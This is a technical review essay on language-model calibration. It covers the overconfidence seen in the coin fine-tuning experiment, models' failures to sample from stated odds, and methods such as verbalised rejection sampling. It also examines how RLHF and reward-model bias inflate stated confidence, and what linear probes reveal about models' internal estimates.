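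Repeated training on the same examples is a more familiar source of overconfidence. When each picture in a training set has one label, an image classifier can keep lowering its training loss by pushing the probability of that label towards 1. This doesn't work with the coin data, because each prompt appears with both answers. Over four passes, each prompt about a 0.8 coin appeared 320 times with one answer and 80 times with the other, and nothing in the prompt indicated which answer would follow.

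### Where a large network could behave differently

In the one-number model, a given error always changes the log odds by the same amount. In a real network, the change depends on the current parameters, which all 60 prompts share. If the log odds became harder to move once the model was confident, q would rise quickly and fall slowly, and its average over time could exceed the true rate. The slowdown would have to be severe, though. For a 0.8 coin, the upward push at q = 0.5 is proportional to 0.30, and the downward pull at q = 0.97 is proportional to 0.17, which is more than half as strong.

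Many training programs also cap unusually large gradients to keep learning stable. This breaks the one-number argument in a way that favours the likelier side, because surprising flips produce the largest gradients. Suppose the program caps the error y − q at 0.12 in either direction. For a 0.8 coin at q = 0.97, the pushes balance:

- up: 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024
- down: 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024.

The model settles at q = 0.97 because of the cap. Without it, the downward push at that value would be 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.194, and q would fall. An optimiser that made every update the same size would drive q to 1, because the likelier side comes up four times as often as the other.

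Gradient capping is a plausible explanation because it is standard and requires neither RLHF nor a secret. However, the cap that gives 0.97 for a 0.8 coin would give 0.95 for a 0.7 coin, far above the reported 0.82. Real training programs cap the gradient of a whole batch, which would make the effect weaker and less predictable.

### Chat models trained on stated odds

Baldelli and colleagues provide evidence on whether a chat model's collapse survives supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on random draws cut the typical error of their 12 chat models by a factor of two to four. The training used 1,988 prompts and changed only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the original network.

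To test whether the adapters had learned to cancel the original model's habits for only one wording, the researchers reworded half of the test prompts in three ways, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Judged by next-token probabilities, every fine-tuned model did better on its worst wording than its original did on its best. Some of the improvement also carried over to requests that state no distribution. When asked for a random day of the week, the original Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" in 80% of runs. After fine-tuning, its most common answer appeared in roughly 40% of runs.

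The study also compared training on one draw at a time, as in Coins, with training on the exact probability of every possible next token. With about the same number of updates, the two methods performed equally well on the four models tested. Learning from single outcomes therefore doesn't seem to be a handicap in itself.

The researchers also ran the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, which helps test whether chat training merely lowers a model's temperature. No temperature gave both valid answers and a good match to the requested distribution. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt in hindsight, the original model had a larger error than both fine-tuned versions for 10 of the 12 models. Changing the temperature can't fix a model's wrong ranking of the possible tokens.

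The Bernoulli results would be the closest to Coins. The researchers tested rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but they report the results only as charts for each model, without separate numbers. The overall result is a median over 12 families of distributions, so one family could do badly with little effect on it.

The remaining error was also fairly large. The study measures error as the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target distribution, from its 5th to its 95th percentile. For a 0.8 coin the width is 1, so the error is |p − q|, or 0.17 for the Coins models. After training on single draws, the 12 models had typical errors of 0.11 to 0.29 on the held-out families, and 0.05 to 0.22 on new parameter settings for families they had trained on. Many of those distributions are harder to imitate than a coin, and the measure doesn't show whether the outputs were too concentrated or too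 spread out. The results show a large improvement, but they don't show that fine-tuned models match distributions more closely than the Coins models did.

These prompts also state the distribution, which the Coins prompts don't. A model could learn to sample from stated odds and still fail to learn an unstated rate from thousands of flips.

### Survey answers with unstated rates

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) comes closer to testing unstated rates. It reports on four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families, trained on individual people's answers to three social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the options, but didn't say what share of the group chose each one. The models had to learn those shares from examples.

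The study measures concentration by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a coin that lands on one side with probability 0.8, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For a model that gives that side a probability of 0.97, it is 0.94. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the true one, which is 1.39 here. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the real ones, and a higher ratio means they are less varied.

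Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 on the surveys. After more than about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. In a separate experiment on programming problems, two models initially produced solutions that were more varied than the human ones, and the other two produced less varied solutions. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level of variation.

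Chat models that started with collapsed answers became about as varied as their data after training on single outcomes with ordinary cross-entropy. This is the best available evidence against simple inheritance. The coin dataset had 6,000 rows for only four coins, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain its different result.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the collision ratio doesn't depend on which answer the model favours. A model that gives 80% to "agree" when 80% of people disagree would still have a ratio of 1. Second, the survey training stopped early, at a point chosen using the loss on separate validation data, whereas the Coins training ran for a fixed four passes. If longer training had made the survey models overconfident, early stopping would have hidden it.

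One model, Qwen3.5-2B, did get worse before it got better. Its median ratio started close to 1, but with a small amount of training data, its ratio on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, rose to 2.22 before falling back. Supervised fine-tuning can make a fairly well-calibrated model too concentrated for a while. The Coins models might have been in a similar phase when training ended, although they had seen far more data per rate.

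The paper explains why limited data can have this effect. Suppose researchers repeat a training run many times with fresh data. Let p be the list of true probabilities and b the average error in the model's probabilities. Then

average model collision − true collision = variance between runs + |b|² + 2 p·b.

The first two terms are never negative. Even if the runs are right on average, so that b is zero, random differences between them raise the average collision probability. If the true probability of heads is 0.8 and two models give 0.7 and 0.9, their average is correct, but their average collision probability is 0.70, compared with a true value of 0.68.

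This kind of noise can't explain the coin result, because the Coins figures average the probabilities themselves, which cancels out random differences between runs. The last two terms can be calculated from the average learned bias of 0.97. The squared error is 0.17² + 0.17² = 0.058, and the final term is 2 × (0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 0.17) = 0.204. Together they make up the whole gap of 0.262 between the average model at 0.97 and the true coin, and the final term accounts for 78% of it. In the paper's test with small networks that had first learned to favour a few common tokens, the final term never accounted for more than 31%. The coin models erred consistently toward the likelier side, which requires a consistent cause.

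### A hidden step in OpenAI's service

A step inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service could explain the coin result. *Connecting the Dots* notes that the researchers had no access to the models' architecture, their earlier training data or the fine-tuning algorithm.

The researchers used a learning-rate multiplier of 1 for Coins, compared with 8 for Functions and 10 for Locations, so the coin setting wasn't especially high. But the multiplier scales a base learning rate, and without knowing that rate, an outsider can't work out how large the updates were.

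The table considers four steps that a service might include. There is no evidence that OpenAI used any of them. Each step's strength is set so that the prediction for a 0.8 coin is 0.97, and the last column gives the resulting prediction for a 0.7 coin.

| Hypothetical step | Strength that gives 0.97 | Prediction for a 0.7 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the training rows with the highest loss | 8.8% of all rows | 0.85 |
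| Lower the temperature after training | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Add reinforcement learning that rewards a match with the training answer | β = 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Cap large gradients | Error capped at 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Reported result | | 0.82 |

Discarding high-loss rows comes closest to explaining the coin result. A service might do this because high-loss rows are often mistakes, and removing them would improve results for most customers. In Coins, the rows with the highest loss are the flips that land on the less likely side. With 0.8 coins, the two biased coins have 3,000 rows, of which 600 show the less likely side. If the service drops 526 of those 600, the likelier side makes up 2,400 of the remaining 2,474 rows, or 97%. With 0.7 coins, dropping the same number leaves the likelier side with 2,100 of 2,474 rows, or 85%. Such a filter would leave the fair coins almost unchanged, and it matches the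 paper's description of logic that helps in the average case but has an unexpected effect on coins.

The prediction of 0.85 still differs from the reported 0.82 by more than rounding can explain. With only two data points, a slightly more complicated rule could fit both perfectly and still be wrong. The calculation shows only that an ordinary data-cleaning step could produce an error of about the right size and shape.

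Some other plausible steps would have the opposite effect. Removing duplicate rows would leave one "H" and one "T" for each form of the basic prompt, so every coin would look fair. Mixing in general chat examples to preserve the model's other skills would tend to keep it close to its starting point, which, by the earlier argument, can't push the average for the 0.8 coins above 0.9.

Outsiders can observe only the finished model's probabilities, and several combinations of hidden steps could produce the same ones. Training on coins with other biases can narrow the options. For a 0.6 coin, the gradient cap in the table should produce a learned bias of 0.92, while the other three steps should produce 0.73 to 0.75. Even a clear result would describe the service's behaviour without revealing its code, and OpenAI may have changed the procedure since 2024.

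### What a replication on open models could show

It would be more informative to repeat Coins on an open base model and its instruction-tuned version, using the same training program for both, because the explanations predict different results for the 0.8 coins.

| Explanation | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of RLHF | About 0.80 | Well above 0.80 |
| A hidden step at OpenAI | About 0.80 | About 0.80 |
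| An ordinary training effect, such as capped gradients | Above 0.80 | Above 0.80 by a similar amount |

The survey results make the explanation in the middle row look more likely than the one in the top row, but four small models and an indirect measure aren't enough to show which is right.

If only the instruction-tuned version overshot, the researchers would have to test a checkpoint saved between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to learn which stage was responsible. They would also need to continue training well beyond four passes. If the learned bias rose to 0.97 and later returned to 0.80, that would point to unfinished training. If it stayed at 0.97, that would mean some part of the procedure was preventing the correction.

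If both versions overshot, the researchers could remove the gradient cap, change the optimiser or lower the learning rate, and see which change brought the bias back to 0.80. If neither overshot, a hidden step at OpenAI would become more plausible, but so would some trait of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the open models lack. In every case, they should also report the probability of heads for each fair coin.

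## Can a model state odds that it cannot reproduce?

The models in the Coins experiment had to work out an unstated rate from thousands of flips. A simpler test puts the rate in the prompt and involves no fine-tuning. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can write "0.7" by copying the number. Answering "heads" in 70% of runs is harder, and most models fail at it.

### Stated odds and example flips

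Gupta and colleagues measured the token probability of heads in open models with at most 12 billion parameters. When the prompt gave no information about the coin, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. The researchers then told the models what percentage of the time the coin lands on heads. This had little effect on the base models, which gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the percentage was. In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

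A base model that always gives heads a 70% probability will look perfectly calibrated on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but will be off by 50 percentage points on one that lands heads 20% of the time, so a good result at one rate means little. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. They could apparently follow the direction of a stated bias, but the result is weaker evidence about whether they could match its size, because near-certain answers don't reduce accuracy at those two rates. On dice, the base models generally did better than the instruction-tuned ones.

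Example flips influenced the models more than a stated rate did. Listing three flips in the prompt clearly reduced the error, although even 100 flips didn't bring the models all the way to the coin's rate.

Gupta and colleagues compared this learning with Bayesian updating, the ideal way to revise an estimate as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n flips should estimate the chance of heads as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.67 after seven heads in ten flips. They showed the models 100 flips, with a 0.75 chance of heads in the first half and 0.25 in the second. The models' probabilities roughly matched those of an ideal observer who gradually forgets. Such an observer multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a factor γ at each new flip, so γ = 1 means perfect memory.

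| Best-fitting γ | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The paper says that instruction-tuned models generally have shorter memories, but that holds for only two of these three pairs. It also attributes most of the models' errors to their biased starting points, though the values of γ suggest that forgetting matters too. At γ = 0.88, the remembered evidence never amounts to more than about eight flips, and at γ = 0.47 it amounts to about two. After a long run of flips from a coin with a rate of 0.7, the estimate would typically be off by 0.12 at γ = 0.88 and by 0.28 at γ = 0.47. Forgetting is sensible when the rate changes halfway through, as it did in this test, but not when it stays fixed.

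### Recognising a coin and flipping it

Larger models can reason well about stated odds and still sample badly from them. Xiao and colleagues used Python to generate sets of 100 coin flips at 11 different rates, then asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each set came from a coin with a given rate. The model was good at ruling out the wrong rates. When they had it produce its own flips and asked the same questions, it often failed to match a set with the rate it had been told to use, except when that rate was 0 or 1.

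The wording of the prompt explained part of the bias. Xiao and colleagues labelled the two outcomes 1 and 0. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama's sampled frequency was off by 0.25 on average across 101 rates. Giving both probabilities, in the better of two orders, cut the average error to 0.12. The best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning had no consistent effect.

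Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, one of which was a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They made 1,000 separate requests per distribution and used a statistical test to check whether the answers could plausibly have come from it. Ten of the models failed on all 15. The test left reasonable room for chance variation. For 1,000 flips of the coin, it would accept any share of heads between about 66.3% and 73.7%. When the models wrote all 1,000 values in one response, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best passed on six.

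Poor sampling can do harm when someone can exploit it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told them to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. Over 1,024 separate requests, each model had at least one server that it almost never inspected. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random patrol.

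Gu and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. When asked for a random digit without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. A pair of OLMo 3 models showed a similar contrast. This adds to the evidence from Lovering and colleagues that much of the collapse comes after pretraining. It doesn't show that base models follow stated odds, because the correct answer here happened to be an even spread. The base models that Gupta and colleagues tested also spread their probability, but the rate in the prompt had little effect on them.

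The most informative test showed that the models could apply odds but had no good source of randomness. It supplied a random number between 0 and 1 and asked the model to use it. For a 0.7 coin, a model could answer "heads" whenever the number was below 0.7. Given seven colours and the number 0.639, Qwen3-32B worked out which seventh of the interval contained the number and correctly chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test when drawing random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed when drawing from a bell curve. When the models had to make up their own starting number for a random-number algorithm, they favoured certain numbers and their answers became biased again.

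### Accepting or rejecting proposed flips

Xiao and colleagues used outside randomness in a different way, which they call verbalised rejection sampling. It adapts a standard statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. For a 0.7 coin, it works as follows:

1. A program flips a fair coin.
2. The prompt describes the 0.7 coin and the fair coin, gives the result of the flip, and asks the model to accept or reject it.
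3. If the model accepts, the program keeps the flip. Otherwise it flips again and sends a new prompt.

The correct probability of accepting a result x is

P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where P is the target distribution, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Here M = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept heads with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7, or about 0.43. Out of 1,000 proposed flips, about 500 are heads, and the model keeps them all. It keeps about 214 of the 500 tails. Heads then make up 500 of the 714 accepted flips, which is 70%.

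With this method, Llama's average error fell from 0.196 to 0.060 across all the rates and wordings. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.03, because each measurement used only 100 flips. The method also helped GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and in most cases it cut the error by more than half.

This is surprising, because the model still has to accept tails at random, and it makes random choices badly. The method works partly because the fair coin supplies some of the randomness, which reduces the effect of the model's errors. If the model always accepts heads and accepts tails with probability a, the final share of heads is 1/(1 + a). Suppose a is 0.30 when it should be 0.43. The share of heads is then 0.77 when it should be 0.70, so an error of 0.13 in a causes an error of only 0.07 in the share of heads.

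The choice about tails is also closer to even than the original flip, so sharpening distorts it less. The table shows what would happen if sharpening multiplied every log odds by 2.5, the factor that turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.97.

| True rate of heads | Direct flips | Accepting or rejecting fair flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

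In this calculation, the benefit almost disappears for strongly biased coins. Llama's actual results stayed close to the true rates across the whole range, so pure sharpening doesn't describe its errors well.

Xiao and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement came from the prompt's wording. To remove the outside randomness, they proposed the same result every time and measured how often Llama accepted it. The average error was 0.117, roughly midway between direct sampling and the full method, so the wording explained only part of the improvement. The model also didn't need to get the arithmetic right. Its written reasoning often left out M, and instructing it to include M raised the full method's error slightly, from 0.060 to 0.073.

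### Multiple-choice answers and completed sentences

The gap also appears when models have to combine several pieces of information. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open-weight models on about 1,300 original scenarios, each presented in two forms. The explicit form is a multiple-choice question, such as the probability that two dice sum to 7. The implicit form is an unfinished sentence, such as "The sum of their faces is equal to", and the researchers measured the token probability of each possible ending.

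Their main example gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and says that 18% of staff work in those wards. For a worker whose ward is unknown, the probability of anxiety is

0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%.

On the multiple-choice question, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, which was 11%. But when it completed a sentence about which condition the worker was most likely to have, it assigned a probability of 99.08% to "anxiety", even though the same calculation gives burnout a probability of 14.6%.

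The model's mistake was choosing the wrong condition, not being nearly certain, because the sentence is meant to name the single most likely condition. The sentence is also a harder task than the multiple-choice question, because it requires three weighted averages and a comparison between them, instead of one average. The example therefore doesn't show that the model had worked out the right diagnosis and failed to use it.

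The scenarios with equally likely options are more convincing because they require no calculation. According to Mondal and colleagues, the models answered explicitly that the options were equally likely. Yet when they completed a sentence about a choice between two such options, they gave "A" a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, depending on the model.

Earlier events also distorted the models' predictions. Llama 3.3's probabilities were nearly even for a single roll of a fair die, but much less even when the prompt mentioned a previous roll. A previous roll carries no information about a die that the prompt describes as fair, unlike the example flips of an unknown coin in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The models may be learning from past results when they shouldn't, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they sometimes avoided the previous result instead of repeating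 it.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, which attributes mode collapse to raters' typicality bias, proposes changing the prompt to remedy it. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The paper argues that a fully collapsed model always gives its most likely response, but that this response depends on the prompt. It is the most typical joke if the user asks for one joke, but if the user asks for a distribution, it is a distribution that may resemble the one the model learned in pretraining.

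When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a US state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. They then asked it for states with probabilities and averaged the results over ten trials. The averaged probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. They would still be wrong for a user who wanted every state to be equally likely.

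In another of the paper's experiments, several models simulated 600 rolls of a fair die with each type of prompt. The table gives the average KL divergence from equal probabilities.

| Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| One roll | 0.926 |
| One roll, after written reasoning | 1.163 |
| One roll per turn of a conversation | 0.119 |
| Five rolls in a list | 0.058 |
| Five rolls in a list, with probabilities | 0.027 |

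For comparison, rolling the same number every time would score 1.79, and 600 rolls of a real die would score about 0.004 on average. Asking for a list accounts for about 97% of the improvement between the first row and the last, so the probabilities contribute little to it.

Lists of die rolls can also have even frequencies without being random. If a model wrote five different numbers in every list and always left out the same one, it would score 0.18. Varying the missing number would bring the score close to zero, but five rolls of a real die are all different only 9% of the time. In an extreme case, Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a long list of digits that repeated every ten values. The overall frequencies in such a list can look even although a reader could predict the next digit.

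Asking for a list also increases variety on requests with many good answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best possible total. On a set of open-ended user requests, the best of 18 models scored 18.5% when the prompt asked for one answer at a time, 19.7% when it asked for two, and 23.8% when it asked for all possible answers. Individual answers were better on average, though, when the model gave one at a time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, on questions with many valid answers, average coverage of those answers rose from 0.10 with direct prompts to 0.64 with plain lists. Adding probabilities to the lists raised it only slightly, to 0.67.

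The probabilities therefore do little for variety, but coverage depends only on which answers appear. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the only possible answers are "heads" and "tails", so the probabilities are the useful part. If the model writes 0.7 and 0.3, a program can use those numbers to draw the flips.

### When a written probability can be sound

A model can state a sound probability for an event even when its token probabilities for that event have collapsed, as long as the prompt gives the odds or enough information to calculate them. Meister and colleagues found this for coins with a stated bias. Llama also correctly handled odds it couldn't reproduce by itself when it ruled out wrong rates, as did Qwen3 when it was given random numbers.

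Collapse also makes a model write its most likely estimate more consistently, which does harm only if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.7, but the model is slightly more likely to write "0.8" than "0.7". Without collapse, repeated runs would reveal its uncertainty, but a fully collapsed model would write "0.8" every time.

That risk is greater when the prompt doesn't contain the odds. The Coins models had to recall a rate from training, and they scored low when asked to write it down. A forecast of rain raises the same problem because the model has to produce its own estimate. A model's accuracy when the prompt states the odds is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. Checking those forecasts requires comparing many of them with what happened. Asking the model to simulate tomorrow's weather 100 times and counting the rainy results wouldn't work, because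 a collapsed model could say "rain" every time and still give a sound probability of 70% when asked for one.

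## Do models overstate confidence in their own answers?

To report its confidence in an answer, a model has to estimate the chance that the answer is correct, because the prompt can't supply that chance as it can a coin's odds. Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how RLHF affects these estimates. One found that chat models' verbalised confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The other found that RLHF pushed verbalised confidence towards the top of the scale.

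### What the two studies compared

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat) on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Each model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was correct.

Most of these models didn't expose their token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer. This share is a sampled frequency, although the study calls it a conditional probability. The table averages the expected calibration error (ECE) over the five models.

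| | Sampled frequency | Verbalised, one guess | Verbalised, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| Science exams | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.256 |

Asking for a probability roughly halved the error on trivia but hardly helped on science exams, where both Claude models did worse. Most of the improvement on science exams and TruthfulQA came from a different prompt, which asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The prompt may also help simply because at most one of four competing guesses can be right, so any probability given to the others leaves less for the first.

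The study also measured how accurate the models were when only their most confident answers counted. But on this measure, sampled frequency beat verbalised confidence for Claude 1 and Llama 2 on both trivia and science.

The second study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), compared models before and after training on preferences. One pair was a Llama 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after RLHF with its usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave ratings near 10. The pattern was similar on five other sets of questions.

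These results are compatible because Tian and colleagues compared two ways of measuring confidence in the same model, while Leng and colleagues used one measure on two versions of a model. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time both before and after RLHF, with these invented averages:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.80 | 0.88 |

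Tian and colleagues often found that, after RLHF, a model's verbalised confidence is closer to 0.70 than its sampled frequency is. But Leng and colleagues found that verbalised confidence is also higher after RLHF than before. Tian and colleagues didn't test any model's verbalised confidence before RLHF, so their results can't show whether RLHF raised it.

### Higher confidence can come with better calibration

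When an overconfident model becomes more confident, its calibration worsens only if its accuracy rises by less than its confidence. Leng and colleagues also trained the supervised Llama 3 8B model with RLHF themselves. When the model answered directly, ordinary PPO lowered its calibration error on four of six tests.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the stated confidence changed. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence. If the model is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The table gives this sum for two of the tests.

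| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common-sense questions** | | | |
| Before RLHF | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.926 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.937 |
| PPO with confidence questions | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.997 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | |
| Before RLHF | 0.411 | 0.461 | 0.873 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.465 | 0.425 | 0.890 |
| PPO with confidence questions | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.988 |

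Ordinary PPO raised confidence by one or two percentage points, but accuracy rose by about five, so calibration improved. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, which fits their results for Mistral 7B but not for Llama. When Mistral answered directly, its calibration error rose on five of the six tests, though never by more than 0.02.

In the version with confidence questions, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model scored the rating along with the answer. After RLHF, the implied average confidence was above 0.98 on all six tests. The ratings also became nearly useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC was between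 0.52 and 0.61 before RLHF and between 0.50 and 0.52 afterwards, where 0.50 is chance.

In these experiments, RLHF had a small effect on stated confidence when training didn't include confidence ratings, but a large effect when the reward model scored such ratings.

### How a reward model can teach overconfidence

The proposed mechanism starts with the people who compare answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that these raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer with a small error over a hedged but accurate one. This step is the least certain, because the paper relies on earlier work for it and adds no experiment on raters.

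If confident wording is more common in the answers that raters prefer, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to the wording itself. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to use that wording.

The RLHF optimum derived earlier shows the effect of this last step. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.1 higher if it ends with a confidence of 9 than if it ends with a 4, and that β is 0.05. RLHF then adds 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the log odds of writing 9. If the model used to write 9 after 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it now does so after 94.5% and 83.1%. The model has become more confident, and the difference between its correct and wrong answers has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 11.

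Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models have such a bias. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random confidence rating to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

In one test, reward models compared two copies of the same response, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. All the models tended to prefer the copy with the high rating, even when the response was the worse of the original pair, although the strength of the bias varied. In another test, which gave the better response the low rating and the worse response the high one, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without ratings.

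Because the copies were identical, differences in quality can't explain the first result. It's less clear how much the bias matters in ordinary training, because preference datasets rarely contain numerical ratings and the bias was weaker without the added instruction.

Comparing two training runs gives better evidence that the reward model was the cause. Both runs included requests for confidence ratings, but one used a reward model that Leng and colleagues had retrained to score worse responses higher when their confidence ratings were low. With that reward model, Llama's calibration error was lower on all six tests, falling from 0.222 to 0.121 on the common-sense questions and from 0.548 to 0.399 on TruthfulQA.

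*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models are still biased towards overconfidence and are also sensitive to the writing style of particular model families.

### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it, which a reward model's bias toward confident wording doesn't explain. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, mainly on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

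The first comparison separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the hidden markers that tell a model which text came from the user and which from the assistant. The average calibration error, measured on the token probabilities of the four options, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models without the template, and 0.22 with it. Post-training therefore accounted for most of the increase, in line with OpenAI's plots for GPT-4.

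The researchers then showed the instruction-tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the assistant's earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
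|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "True" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would instead have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

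In ordinary use, that inference would be partly justified. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, an answer it chose has a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. But in the MMLU experiment, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn. The model hadn't chosen most of these answers, so their appearance in its reply was no evidence that they were right.

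This design also makes the bias look more harmful than it may be in practice. Only a quarter of the answers were correct, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The models were overconfident whether the options appeared as the assistant's answers or the user's. Their confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but depending on the measure, the total averaged between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

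The experiments on open-ended questions partly address this objection, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the answers there as self-generated. Stated percentages were still higher for answers in the assistant's reply, by an average of 10 points on school mathematics, 8 points on TruthfulQA and 17 points on an open-ended version of MMLU. The calibration error was also higher. However, one prompt for stated percentages asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the effect could come from that wording rather than the answer's position.

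### Does the model know better than it says?

A model that states 90% confidence in answers that are right half the time may compute no better estimate, or it may compute one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. To distinguish these possibilities, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

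The researchers ran the model 50 times on each question and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that accuracy. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and the prompt didn't mention confidence.

In the base version of Qwen2.5, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy when the researchers grouped questions into bins. At the best layer, the probe explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about whether the model would succeed.

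A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating, and explained up to 85% of its variation. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and Miao and Ungar measured the cosine between the two directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

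In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so this is about what we would expect if the directions were unrelated. A single direction could miss shared structure, so a further test compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random groups.

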